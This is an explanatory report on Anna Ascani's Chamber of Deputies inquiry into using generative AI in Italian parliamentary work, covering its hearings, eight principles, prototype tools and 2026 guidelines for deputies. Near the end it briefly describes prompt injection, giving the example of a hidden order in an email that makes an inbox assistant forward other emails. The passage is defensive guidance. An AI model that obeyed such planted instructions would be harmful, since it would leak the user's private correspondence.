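# Anna Ascani and the Italian Chamber of Deputies' inquiry into artificial intelligence

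## Who is Anna Ascani, and which AI inquiry did Ascani lead?

Anna Ascani is an Italian politician of the centre-left Partito Democratico (PD) and one of the four Vice-Presidents of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian Parliament. She has done her main work on artificial intelligence as president of the Chamber's Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities, which investigated between April 2023 and January 2024 how parliament might use AI in its own work. The committee then promoted a competition for AI tools, which, according to the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, drew 28 projects from universities and research centres. On 30 July 2026 it took up draft guidelines on AI for deputies, which Il Sole 24 Ore covered in *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. In *Ascani*, a 2026 interview in Il Sole 24 Ore, she called AI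 "a form of augmented intelligence" that should support the institution's work, and said the final responsibility lies with the person who uses it.

### Career

Ascani comes from Città di Castello, a town in Umbria, where she stood for the council in 2006, at 18, on a civic list called Centro Democratico. According to *Anna Ascani*, a profile from Luiss, a university in Rome, she was the youngest candidate. In 2008 she joined the PD's regional secretariat. She took a first degree in philosophy at Perugia in 2009 and a master's at Trento in 2012. In the party's parliamentary primaries that December, she won 5,463 votes in the province of Perugia, placing third overall and first among the women. She entered the Chamber in 2013 and has sat there since.

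Her early parliamentary work was mostly about schools and culture. She sat on the committee for culture, science and education, and in July 2017 took charge of culture on the PD's national executive. In 2019 she ran in the party's leadership primary as Roberto Giachetti's running mate. They came third, but that March Ascani became one of the party's two vice-presidents, a post she held until March 2023.

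Her first government job, from 13 September 2019, was Deputy Minister of Education, University and Research under Giuseppe Conte, with responsibility for school buildings. When the government split the ministry in January 2020, she stayed on as Deputy Minister of Education. She took on digital policy in the next government, led by Mario Draghi. 5G Italy's *Anna Ascani*, a conference biography, lists her as undersecretary at the Ministry of Economic Development from 1 March 2021, responsible for telecommunications, the digital transition of industry, information and communication technologies, and cooperatives. Italian governments distinguish deputy ministers from ordinary undersecretaries, and the two titles are easy to confuse in her case. The appointments list in *Consiglio dei ministri n 3 del 24 febbraio 2021* (2021), from the builders' association ANCE, marks two of her colleagues at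 the ministry as deputy ministers, but not Ascani.

Ascani had worked on digital policy for about a year and a half when she became Vice-President of the Chamber in October 2022. She was also a doctoral student in political theory, according to Camera dei deputati's *Anna Ascani*, her entry in the Chamber's historical portal. She completed the doctoral programme in politics at Luiss in 2024, the year her committee published its report on AI.

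### What a Vice-President does, and what the Supervisory Committee can decide

Under the Rules of Procedure (Chamber of Deputies, 2025), the four Vice-Presidents assist the President of the Chamber, currently Lorenzo Fontana, and stand in when the President is absent. When presiding, a Vice-President gives deputies the floor, moderates debate, keeps order and announces the results of votes. The office is quite visible but carries no special power over what the Chamber legislates.

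The post also comes with a seat on the Bureau (*Ufficio di Presidenza*), the Chamber's governing body. The Bureau consists of the President, the Vice-Presidents, three Quaestors who oversee administration and spending, and at least eight Secretaries. It decides on the Chamber's budget and regulates how its offices work. Each deputy may write only two names on the ballot for the four vice-presidencies, which makes it hard for a majority to take all of them. The rules also require every parliamentary group to have a place on the Bureau. This is how a deputy from the PD, in opposition since the 2022 election, can hold one of the Chamber's senior posts.

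The Supervisory Committee is a permanent body that acts on the Bureau's behalf. Its field is documentation, meaning the research, briefings and data that the Chamber's staff prepare for deputies and publish for everyone else. The inquiry's final report, the Chamber of Deputies' *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024) (below, "the 2024 report"), gives the committee four tasks:

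- It draws up general guidelines for the departments and offices that produce documentation.
- It submits proposals on documentation to other bodies of the Chamber, and gives them opinions when they ask.
- It sets the criteria on which public authorities, other organisations and private individuals may have access to the material.
- It approves the Chamber's publications plan.

The Supervisory Committee does not examine bills or vote on amendments, which is the job of the full Chamber and its standing committees, each responsible for one policy area. It can propose a budget for a new AI system or a change in how the Chamber's offices are organised, but the Bureau decides. The AI principles produced at the end of the inquiry are therefore guidance for the Chamber and place no duty on technology companies or ministries.

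The inquiry's committee had twelve deputies, including Ascani, from both sides of the Chamber. Paolo Trancassini of Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, and Fabrizio Cecchetti of the Lega served alongside Gilda Sportiello of the Five Star Movement and Elisabetta Piccolotti of the Greens and Left Alliance. Giachetti, Ascani's former running mate, was also a member, by then representing Italia Viva. Although Ascani was an opposition politician, the report came from a cross-party body within the Chamber's own administration, which probably helps to explain why the Chamber acted on it. Conzutti (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy Reclaiming Lawmaking in the Digital Era*, treats the inquiry as part of a wider shift in which legislatures long wary of new technology have started to take an interest in "ParlTech", or parliamentary technology.

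### Why a documentation committee took up AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a request, which the user can phrase in ordinary language. Text generators rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text which words are likely to follow others and uses this to build its answers. An office that summarises bills, compares laws and answers deputies' questions is an obvious place to try it.

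Mistakes also have serious consequences there. A hallucination is a false statement that a generative AI system presents as fact, such as a judgment that no court ever gave. The model generates plausible text, so an invented reference to a law looks just like a real one until somebody looks it up. In the 2024 report, the Chamber of Deputies listed hallucinations among the technology's problems, along with threats to personal data, breaches of copyright and the risk of manipulation. The Chamber had already used older forms of AI for some time, and its staff checked the quality of the results before release. Generative AI makes that check harder because it produces far more text, and its errors are written as fluently as the rest.

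### Three inquiries that are easy to confuse

In the autumn of 2023 three separate bodies of the Chamber were investigating AI at the same time. Ascani led one of them.

| Who ran it | Subject | Opened | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory Committee (president: Ascani) | AI in support of parliamentary work | April 2023 | January 2024; report in February 2024 |
| Standing committee on productive activities, trade and tourism | AI and Italian industry | 3 August 2023 | 24 April 2024 |
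| Standing committee on labour | AI and work, especially generative AI | 28 September 2023 | 19 March 2025 |

The three are also easy to confuse because they shared witnesses. Microsoft, Meta and Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, appeared before all three. The word "inquiry" is also confusing. Under the Chamber's rules, a full parliamentary inquiry has the same investigative powers as the judicial authorities, and the Chamber has to approve it by the procedure for a bill. These were fact-finding investigations, a more limited procedure. The two standing committees used Rule 144, which allows a committee, with the agreement of the Chamber's President, to invite anyone who can provide useful information, and requires it to adopt a document with its findings at the end.

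The productive activities committee held 82 hearings over 17 sittings, with industry associations, companies, academics and trade unions. Its main conclusion, in Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), was that Italy must speed up the digitalisation of its firms, especially small and medium-sized ones. As evidence, it cited that about half of large Italian companies had tried some AI solution, while adoption among small and medium-sized firms was 18%. It also cited an estimate that generative AI could add up to €312 billion a year to the Italian economy, or 18% of GDP, for the same number of hours worked. Italy is unlikely to get near that figure soon, because only 46% of people aged 16 to 74 have minimal computing knowledge. The committee also wanted Italy to rely less on technology from the big global companies, partly by developing open-source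 models. This reflected a concern raised in the hearings that if AI becomes part of every production process, whoever controls the AI can stop production.

The labour committee heard witnesses from October 2023 to June 2024, starting with the labour minister, Marina Calderone, and approved its conclusions nine months later. In Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), it stressed training most. It said workers need to understand what an AI system can do and judge its answers critically, and it wanted a continuous national effort instead of scattered courses. It also wanted stronger social protection for people who lose their jobs, though it is uncertain how many people that might be. Officials of the European Commission's research service cited an estimate that generative AI would affect 1.8 million Italian public employees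 and could replace 220,000 of them, while several companies told the committee that they expected little replacement or a net gain in jobs.

There is no sign that Ascani took part in either of these investigations. Neither final document lists her as a witness, though she could still have attended a hearing as a deputy. She did speak later at a joint sitting of the productive activities and transport committees on 28 May 2025 (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The committees were considering the government's AI bill, which became Law 132/2025. The industry inquiry had closed more than a year earlier.

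### The AI Act

All three bodies were working while the European Union finished the AI Act, its general law on AI. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the European Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 and the member states approved it in May. Ascani's committee therefore heard its witnesses before the law was final. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in Italy without a separate national law.

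The Act sets duties according to the risk of each use. It bans the riskiest practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them better or worse as a result. It also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, are lawful under strict conditions. An employer introducing such a system at work must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. A third group of uses carries transparency duties, such as marking content as AI-generated. Most everyday uses carry few obligations or none.

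The timetable has changed since the inquiries, so the dates in the labour committee's document are no longer reliable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, from August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The EU then amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

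The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the postponement the amendment with the greatest practical impact. The watermarking of AI-generated content was delayed only to 2 December 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments also added new prohibited practices and gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for the Act, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In December 2026, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models apply, and the first of the high-risk duties is still a year away.

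## What did the inquiry hear, and what did it conclude?

The inquiry heard 14 speakers in just under nine months. It concluded that the Chamber should bring generative AI into its work in three steps, starting with its documentation offices, and drew up eight principles for doing so. Half of the speakers came from AI companies, and the committee did not test any tool. The 2024 report is therefore more useful as a set of conditions for trying AI than as evidence that AI works well in a parliament.

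### The hearings and the American mission

The committee began five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had finished all but one of its hearings by mid-July.

| Date | Speakers |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | Paolo Benanti (Pontifical Gregorian University); Rita Cucchiara (University of Modena and Reggio Emilia) |
| 3 May 2023 | Maurizio Ferraris (University of Turin); Gianluca Misuraca (polytechnic universities of Madrid and Milan) |
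| 6 June 2023 | Pier Luigi Dal Pino and Mattia De Rosa (Microsoft) |
| 15 June 2023 | Alessio Del Bue (Italian Institute of Technology); Nestor Maslej (Stanford University) |
| 28 June 2023 | Anna Makanju (OpenAI) |
| 5 July 2023 | Gianfranco Basti (Pontifical Lateran University) |
| 11 July 2023 | Naila Murray and Angelo Mazzetti (Meta) |
| 9 January 2024 | Michael Sellitto and Orowa Sikder (Anthropic) |

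Seven speakers worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, and the other seven for universities and research institutes. The list includes no trade union, data protection authority or digital rights group.

A delegation also visited Seattle and San Francisco from 22 to 26 October 2023. According to the Chamber of Deputies, it met senior executives of Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as researchers from Stanford. The 2024 report covers the mission in a few lines and does not record who argued what.

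This was a small inquiry. By comparison, the standing committee on productive activities heard 88 speakers and collected 64 written contributions for its parallel investigation into AI and industry, according to the Camera dei deputati. Ascani's committee had a narrower subject, and it received longer papers from three of its academics, Benanti, Cucchiara and Misuraca, but none from companies.

### What the speakers told the committee

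Benanti began by explaining how AI reaches its answers. Older machines followed fixed "if this, then that" instructions, while AI systems look for correlations, which can mislead. In Benanti's example, scientists explain rain by the state of the atmosphere, but a system that works by correlation might conclude that it rains because people have opened their umbrellas. This matters for a parliamentary research office because deputies usually want to know what a law will cause. Benanti wanted legal and ethical rules that require people to check what AI produces.

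A second concern was nudging, which means steering people towards a choice without forcing them. Benanti warned that a system that predicts what people will do can also lead them to do it, and so influence a whole community.

Ferraris was more confident about the limits of machines. He argued that they can replace some human work but cannot take decisions, because a living thing has one life and limited time, while a machine can be switched off and started again. For the same reason, he thought politicians cannot delegate their decisions. But his argument is about what a decision is, and it offers little protection against the influence that worried Benanti, since a deputy who accepts every draft the software produces has still formally decided.

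Basti doubted that human supervision would be enough, partly because machines react much faster than people. Basti proposed writing ethical rules into the algorithms using deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, and checking compliance with an automated audit. For example, a program that trades shares for maximum profit could include a rule against using mafia capital. The committee did not take up this proposal, and its principles place responsibility on people.

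Misuraca's main concern was digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to develop and govern AI for itself. Without it, American and Chinese systems could decisively influence European politics. Cucchiara wrote that foreign companies own most of the large language models, so a parliament that relies only on them may lose track of its information unless it negotiates precise agreements. Cucchiara suggested either adapting commercial products while keeping ownership of the data, or building new ones with Italian research centres and start-ups.

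Dal Pino, from Microsoft, also wanted Europe to do more than regulate, but recommended that it encourage start-ups to develop applications. These start-ups would often still depend on someone else's model, so this would do little for sovereignty in Misuraca's sense.

The company witnesses were most useful on hallucinations. Makanju acknowledged that OpenAI's models sometimes produced them and suggested using a model as an assistant to a database. Parliament could connect a model to its own legislation and ask, for instance, whether it had already passed a similar law. De Rosa described the same approach at Portugal's Ministry of Justice, whose website let people ask about family law in ordinary language and gave a direct answer with a list of sources.

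The witnesses differed on how far AI can be prevented from inventing information. De Rosa's solution was to confine the system to a large document base. Makanju spoke only of mitigating the problem. Cucchiara thought that new products would solve it only in part, because it comes from the way these models learn. Cucchiara's caution seems right, because a model can be given the correct law and still summarise it wrongly.

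Sellitto, from Anthropic, said that models improve as developers make them bigger, but that rising costs have pushed universities out of much of the research. According to Maslej, academic institutions released most of the important machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 major models and academia three. Sellitto wanted governments to invest ambitiously in their own capacity to monitor and evaluate AI, so that private companies would not hold all of this knowledge. This is practical advice for a parliament, which has to rely on what the seller tells it if it cannot evaluate a model itself.

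### Investment, ethics and regulation

The committee drew general conclusions and attached no budget or deadline to any of them. It found that AI needs investment in research, trained people and environmental measures, and that public administrations must hire or train staff who understand how the systems work and what can go wrong. Data centres use huge amounts of energy and need constant cooling, so the committee wanted serious measures to limit their emissions.

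The committee's ethical conclusions begin with human dignity, because systems that recognise faces, predict reactions and steer behaviour can turn people into objects of control. The committee also warned that a model's answers may carry a political, religious or ethical slant from the texts used to train it. Training data may include personal information about people who have never used the system and may not know it exists. Because AI is expensive, it may also deepen inequalities.

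The committee wanted timely national and European rules that were "technology-neutral", meaning that they govern what people do with AI, whatever technique it uses. It also thought elected bodies had a duty to direct AI towards the public good and to defend themselves against its risks.

### Three steps, from offices to citizens

The committee proposed that the Chamber adopt generative AI gradually, after testing it and evaluating the results:

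1. The documentation offices would use it to prepare material for the examination of bills and the oversight of government policy.
2. Individual deputies would use it to help prepare bills and the documents with which they question or instruct the government.
3. Citizens would get a tool for searching parliamentary information in ordinary language, including what each deputy has done on a subject.

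This order is sensible because staff in the documentation offices can catch a mistake before it reaches a deputy, whereas nobody checks the answer when a citizen asks a chatbot what a deputy did on pensions. The Chamber's rules require standing committees to gather thorough information before they decide on a bill, and the documentation offices do much of that work.

The offices also had some experience with AI, which the Chamber first introduced in the 1990s to classify parliamentary documents. It later added machine translation, a system that sorts amendments, and speech recognition for its reports of debates. It has used automatic subtitles on its web television since 2020. The projects that followed the inquiry, Norma, MSE and DepuChat, correspond to the three steps.

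The weak point is that deputies did not have to wait for the second step. Ernesto Belisario, a lawyer who reviewed other parliaments' practice for the 2024 report, found that the use of generative AI to draft legislation had mostly come from individual members acting on their own initiative. Deputies could do the same with just a browser before the Chamber provided a tool, so guidance for them was urgent from the beginning.

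### The eight principles

The committee wanted every AI project in parliament to respect eight principles, in addition to Italian and European law.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Parliament has all the information and rights it needs to explain how its AI systems work. Decisions and processes are public and comprehensible, and AI products are clearly recognisable as such. |
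| Information integrity | The data and documents used for training are of good quality, and the output is reliable enough to prevent errors and hallucinations. |
| Human accountability | People keep control. Those who choose a system and those who use it can account for their decisions, and they respect the law, parliament's prerogatives and individual rights. |
| Training, skills and awareness | Users receive training, parliament has up-to-date legal and technical expertise, and people know the limits of AI as well as its potential. |
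| Public participation | Decisions about AI in parliament draw on the widest possible contribution from those concerned, with public debate, particularly with researchers and the AI industry. |
| Security and robustness | Systems protect the integrity and availability of parliament's data and work properly even in unforeseen conditions. |
| Public benefit | AI serves the public, respects constitutional principles and fundamental rights, and favours environmental sustainability. |
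| Preventing interference | Use of AI is impartial and non-manipulative, and protects parliament's independence from undue interference. |

Transparency is probably the most demanding of these principles. A company that sells access to a closed model may be unwilling or unable to explain in detail how the model works, so a parliament that applied the principle literally would have to reject some of the best products.

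Other principles are hard to apply because they have no measurable standard. The information integrity principle requires reliable output but sets no acceptable error rate. Belisario wrote that parliaments should introduce generative AI in a structured way only after tests show that it meets the principles, but the 2024 report does not describe such a test. The security principle mentions the integrity and availability of data but not confidentiality, although Belisario noted that guidelines in Britain, the United States and Singapore already told users not to enter confidential information.

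The committee called the principles proposals open to discussion and did not claim that the list was complete. In *The hand on the pen*, an article on generative AI in the Italian parliament, Gangi Chiodo (2026) argued that the AI Act leaves a significant gap on lawmaking. Gangi Chiodo wants enforceable standards, not just self-regulation, to keep AI an assistant rather than the author of legislation. The eight principles are self-regulation, and nobody outside the Chamber can enforce them.

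### How an assurance from OpenAI became a consensus

After summarizing the testimony, the 2024 report lists 17 points on which the experts agreed and 15 on which they differed. The committee states in the foreword to the Italian original, Camera dei deputati's *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare* (2024), that AI systems produced both lists.

A footnote explains that a system called Amaca GVS condensed summaries of the speeches into main points, then identified the points of agreement and disagreement. It used several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whose makers, OpenAI and Meta, had both testified.

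Item 10 on the list of agreements, which covers data security, refers to a "strong emphasis" on ensuring that developers do not train on clients' data and that they keep it only briefly, to prevent misuse. Among the 14 summaries, only Makanju's contains anything similar, in almost the same words, and Makanju was describing OpenAI's own service. Item 10 omits the company's name, so OpenAI's promise reads like a standard that all the experts supported.

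The original testimony was also less reassuring. Makanju immediately added that users could switch off training to keep OpenAI from using their data. They wouldn't need to if the company never trained on anybody's data, so the promise probably covered only some customers. A deputy who pasted an unpublished amendment into a chatbot would need to know whether the promise covered them, but item 10 doesn't mention that some customers might not be covered.

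The same assurance also appears on the list of disagreements, where the software set it against the need to give models extensive and accurate documents. The two are compatible, and a parliament would want both. Another supposed disagreement is between two points that Sellitto made one after the other: that bigger models perform better, and that rising costs have excluded academia.

The claim about client data really was in the testimony, so this was not a hallucination in the usual sense, and a clerk checking for invented facts would have found nothing wrong. The software misattributed what was said, and in a parliament, who said something can matter as much as what they said. The committee deserves credit for disclosing the method and naming the models, as its transparency principle requires, but it would have done better to have somebody check each "agreement" against the speeches.

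### Did the companies shape the result?

D'Albergo and Giovanelli (2025) argue in *Politiche dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a sociological study of AI policy, that large technology companies promote self-regulation and other soft rules, often to prevent binding ones.

The testimony fits this pattern only in part. Mazzetti, from Meta, asked for flexible regulation that would let the technology develop. But Makanju supported regulation by democratic governments and thought the draft AI Act needed more detail on some points. Dal Pino presented a Microsoft plan under which governments would lead on safety standards, and explicitly preferred regulation to self-regulation for one of the plan's main measures.

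The call for technology-neutral rules is the clearest sign of the companies' influence. In its account of how it worked, the committee says this idea became clear during the American mission, where it met six companies and one university. In the executive summary, it presents the idea as a finding of the whole investigation. The idea is common among lawmakers, so the committee could have reached it anyway, and the account of the mission is too brief to show whether it would have.

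Two of the academics stressed digital sovereignty, the most awkward point for American suppliers, but none of the eight principles mentions it. The closest is the principle on preventing interference. However, the transparency principle requires more of suppliers than any company witness had offered. The evidence leaned towards the companies, particularly on what the products could do, but it does not show that they wrote the conclusions.

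In its 2024 report, the committee also printed company claims without checking or commenting on them. De Rosa told the committee that Italian was the language these systems understood best. That is almost certainly wrong, because developers trained the leading models of the time mostly on English. Makanju described GPT-4 as the safest model available.

The report also contains very little information about how well AI tools perform. Belisario cited 90% accuracy for a tool that compares bills in the US House of Representatives, and more than 90% for speech recognition in Japan's lower house, but did not explain how either figure was measured. These tools do different jobs from a chatbot, so the figures do not help predict how often a chatbot would get a parliamentary briefing wrong.

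### Catastrophic risk, and a picture from 2023

The 2024 report discusses neither mass deaths caused by AI nor loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people cannot stop them. It does mention that Microsoft's plan included "safety brakes" for unforeseen risks. Makanju mentioned OpenAI's aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, but the summary of the testimony does not cover what would happen if it did not. Benanti's paper warns of a "control society" in which digital systems control people and erode their freedom, which could happen even if the systems work as designed. The committee mentioned false information, hacking and cyberattacks as malicious uses.

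The 2024 report does not assess extreme risks, though a speaker may have raised them in the room, since it contains summaries and not transcripts. The committee's subject was parliamentary documentation, so one would not expect much about them. Even so, it had set out to examine what AI means for the stability of democracies, and it heard from two of the companies building the most advanced models. ANSA, the Italian news agency, reported that Ascani described the committee's line at the presentation on 14 February 2024 as "neither apocalyptic nor integrated", a phrase taken from the title of Umberto Eco's book on mass culture.

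The inquiry heard about the technology as it stood in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model. The witnesses mostly discussed generative AI as an assistant that drafts, summarises, translates and answers questions. Misuraca and Belisario both said that 10% of the world's parliaments had adopted AI, a figure from 2020. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, puts the share at 88%, based on preliminary data. The two surveys may not have counted the same things, but the difference is too large for that to explain most of it. In 2023 the committee was advising a parliament on whether and how to adopt AI. Most parliaments have now done so, and according to the IPU they are struggling to adapt their governance, skills and culture quickly enough.

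## How has the Chamber used generative AI since the inquiry?

Since the inquiry, the Chamber has developed three generative AI tools out of a competition for researchers and has adopted guidelines on AI for deputies. The guidelines are detailed but voluntary. The tools are harder to judge because the Chamber does not appear to have published any test results.

The Chamber already used AI for routine jobs, such as transcribing speeches for the official record and sorting amendments. *Quando il Parlamento incontra la "tecnica"* (Verrigno, 2026) describes using such technology on amendments as a distinctive feature of the Italian parliament. These systems had narrow tasks, and staff could usually check the results against something definite, such as the recording of a speech.

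### The 2024 call for proposals

On 14 February 2024, the day it presented its report, the Supervisory Committee invited researchers to propose generative AI tools for the Chamber by 31 May. Camera dei deputati's *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa* sets out the terms. The committee wanted prototypes for the documentation offices and for deputies, each with a feasibility study and a way of measuring results. It asked only for ideas on tools for citizens.

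The list of eligible applicants included university centres, research institutes, individual researchers and postgraduate students with a letter from a professor, but not companies. Ascani later said that the committee had turned to universities and research centres to uphold transparency and ethics. But Camera dei deputati's *FAQ* for applicants allowed prototypes to use paid outside services, such as ChatGPT's programming interface, and said the judges would assess what the applicants had added. A company could therefore still supply the model, the part that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

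A technical commission appointed by the committee could give each proposal up to 24 points. The committee could add up to 12 for quality, and it chose the winners. The technical points covered six criteria, worth four points each:

- combining text with images, audio and video
- the number of languages supported
- handling of sources, including links to them
- production of graphs, images and videos
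- placing information in time and on a map
- accuracy

This weighting is odd because the committee described reliability and limiting hallucinations as essential, yet accuracy counted for no more than the ability to make graphs and videos. In theory, a tool could score zero for accuracy and still get 32 out of 36 points. The committee could have corrected for this in its quality score, but the terms set no criteria for that score.

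The prizes were €10,000 for each of the two prototypes and €5,000 for the best idea. *Intelligenza artificiale nel Parlamento italiano*, a forum post that draws on the Chamber's website, lists the winners:

- **Legislab**, by the Politecnico di Milano and the Einaudi Institute, analyses Italian legislation and helps the Chamber's offices monitor laws.
- **GenAI4Lex** came from the University of Bologna, Luiss, the National Research Council and the University of Turin.
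- **DepuChat** came from Roma Tre University and the University of Florence.

Only DepuChat kept its name. The Chamber probably built Norma on Legislab, which has much the same purpose, and MSE on GenAI4Lex, which apparently won for the drafting work that MSE covers. It is unclear how much of the original designs survived. The terms allowed the Chamber to base its own systems on the winning proposals but did not require it to.

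### Norma, MSE and DepuChat

By June 2025 the Chamber's staff were completing all three prototypes. Ascani described them on 12 June at a book launch in the Chamber. Taglialatela (2025) reported on the launch for a law journal in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

| | Norma | MSE | DepuChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting complex documents, such as the Chamber's report on legislation | Drafting amendments and other proposals | Answering questions about deputies' positions and activities |
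| Users | The Chamber's staff | Deputies | Citizens |
| Data | Documents that staff have verified | Legislation and parliamentary papers | Only the Chamber's own certified documents |
| Human check | Staff oversee the drafting | The deputy decides what to submit | Staff control the source documents |

Ascani thought Norma could eventually help with all the briefings that the Chamber's offices write. At the same event, Fabrizio Castaldi, the Chamber's secretary general, called Norma a tool for writing amendments. This was probably a mistake by Castaldi or in the write-up, because it contradicts Ascani's description and the article's abstract.

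Castaldi's main concern was the quality of the information given to AI systems. Castaldi said that people treat parliamentary documents as certified, as they did during the Covid pandemic, so staff must verify the data before an AI system uses it. Ascani acknowledged that verification is not enough, because DepuChat could still hallucinate even if it used open-source software and a closed set of documents. The tool is meant to help voters hold deputies to account, so an error would undermine its purpose. The staff were working to reduce the risk, but Taglialatela's account does not explain how.

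MSE is meant to help deputies write clear proposals that do not duplicate existing law. Ascani hoped this would make Italian legislation more coherent. But MSE could also make it less coherent, because deputies may submit more amendments if they are easier to write. The Chamber could check whether they do by counting amendments before and after it introduces the tool.

Ascani said that outside groups would "challenge" the prototypes to make them more robust. The Chamber does not appear to have published the results or an error rate for any of the three. It is also unclear whether the tools are in regular use as of December 2026. Press reports on the new guidelines do not mention them, although the guidelines would be an obvious place to recommend a Chamber-approved drafting tool to deputies.

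The Chamber had internal rules for this work. Paola Severino, president of Italy's National School of Administration, said at the book launch that they covered risk assessment, data protection, the quality of results and staff training. *Conferenza interparlamentare* (2026), a briefing by the Italian Senate and Chamber for a parliamentary conference in Nicosia that January, also covers the rules for trials of generative AI.

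The inquiry had proposed introducing AI tools for offices first, then deputies, then citizens, but the Chamber developed all three tools together. DepuChat was still an idea when the other two projects had prototypes, but by June 2025 it had reached the same stage as the others. The Chamber could still follow the planned order by releasing the tools one at a time.

### The G7 meeting in Verona

At the launch of the 2024 report, Lorenzo Fontana, the Chamber's President, called for institutions to bring their AI projects together, according to ANSA. The Chamber planned to present the three winning projects when the Speakers of the G7 parliaments met in Verona from 5 to 7 September 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency.

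Available accounts of what came of this are rather vague. Riccardo Luna, the journalist who moderated the book launch, said the G7 had praised the Chamber's pioneering role. Castaldi said the Chamber wanted its administration to be a reference point in Europe and the world, and that this recognition had come within two years. Both were speaking at the Chamber's own event, and the accounts don't report either of them citing a declaration or naming a parliament that had adopted the Italian approach. They therefore show, at most, that the Chamber received praise at the meeting. It is uncertain whether the Speakers agreed on any joint work on AI.

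Ascani's role in Verona is also unclear. The projects came from the committee she leads, so she had good reason to be involved, but this was a meeting of Speakers, and the Chamber's Speaker is Fontana. The 2026 guidelines are better evidence of exchange between parliaments, because the committee reviewed foreign experience for them and borrowed a rule from the French National Assembly.

### What the 2026 guidelines advise

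The committee began examining the draft guidelines on 30 July 2026 and expected to adopt them in September. It adopted them on 2 December, according to Zazoom's *Camera* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The draft had four essential rules, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report of 2 August, took from the committee's statement:

1. People keep control of the content that AI produces.
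2. Users do not share confidential data or documents with public systems.
3. Users verify sources and generated information.
4. Users are open about AI when it significantly affects material meant for the public.

Piccioli (2026) writes in *IA e Parlamento, istruzioni per l'uso* that the final version has a fifth rule, on choosing suitable tools. Briotti (2026) reports in *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* that this version runs to 56 pages and that the committee developed it with universities and scientific experts.

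Deputies and their staff should review everything an AI system produces. The committee gives them 18 questions to ask before, during and after using AI, along with advice on writing precise requests. It warns about invented judgments, outdated legal references, and summaries that get each fact right but leave out inconvenient positions. The last warning is especially useful because looking up the citations would not reveal the omission. To find it, a deputy would have to read the original document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

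Users should keep unpublished bills and amendments, political strategies and confidential negotiations out of chatbots, because the material could end up on foreign servers or a company could use it to train a commercial model. The inquiry's eight principles do not include this advice.

**Labelling.** Deputies should declare when public content comes from AI and always label deepfakes and other synthetic material.

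Under the French rule of *savoir renoncer*, knowing when to give something up, deputies should not use AI when the data is confidential or when they cannot verify the result. They should also use an ordinary search engine for photographs and well-known facts, partly because data centres consume water and energy. This probably saves less than it used to, since large search engines now often add their own AI answers.

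On security, the committee covers phishing and prompt injection. Phishing is when an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or data. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or email so that an AI system will follow them. For example, an assistant that can read a deputy's inbox might open a message containing a hidden order to forward other emails. Piccioli points out that an office that gives an assistant access to its email and calendar is an attractive target.

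The committee also encourages each deputy to write an AI policy for their office. This may be the most important practical step, since assistants probably do much of the research and drafting for the documents deputies sign.

### The guidelines are voluntary, but the law is not

The guidelines do not bind deputies, and breaking them carries no sanction. Piccioli notes that they mostly use phrases like "it is advisable", and explains that the Chamber's administration has no authority over how deputies carry out their mandate.

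Other parliaments have been stricter. According to Piccioli, the Spanish Senate allows only authorised systems and forbids users to enter information covered by parliamentary secrecy, even into internal systems. Norway's parliament, the Storting, considers only its own purpose-built tool safe. The Spanish example suggests that the Chamber's softer approach was partly a choice, although the two countries' parliamentary rules differ. The Chamber could at least have made the rule on confidential documents binding, because a leaked draft can harm people other than the deputy who leaked it.

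Some of the advice corresponds to legal duties. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A deputy who follows the advice on human control will therefore often have no legal duty to label the text.

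Human review does not remove the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes, and Law 132/2025 also made it a crime to cause harm by spreading them. Bresciani and Palmirani (2025) conclude in *AI Act and National Parliaments* that the Act applies to parliaments but imposes relatively minimal obligations on them, so each parliament has to decide how seriously to take the risks.

Piccioli argues that the guidelines still have political weight because the media and voters can judge deputies against them. Voters could do this more easily if they could read the guidelines, but Briotti reports that the Chamber published them on its internal portal, and by 5 December there was no sign of a public copy. The Chamber should put the text on its website. The committee's own transparency principle calls for public and comprehensible processes, and there is little reason to keep advice on how deputies should use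 AI confidential.

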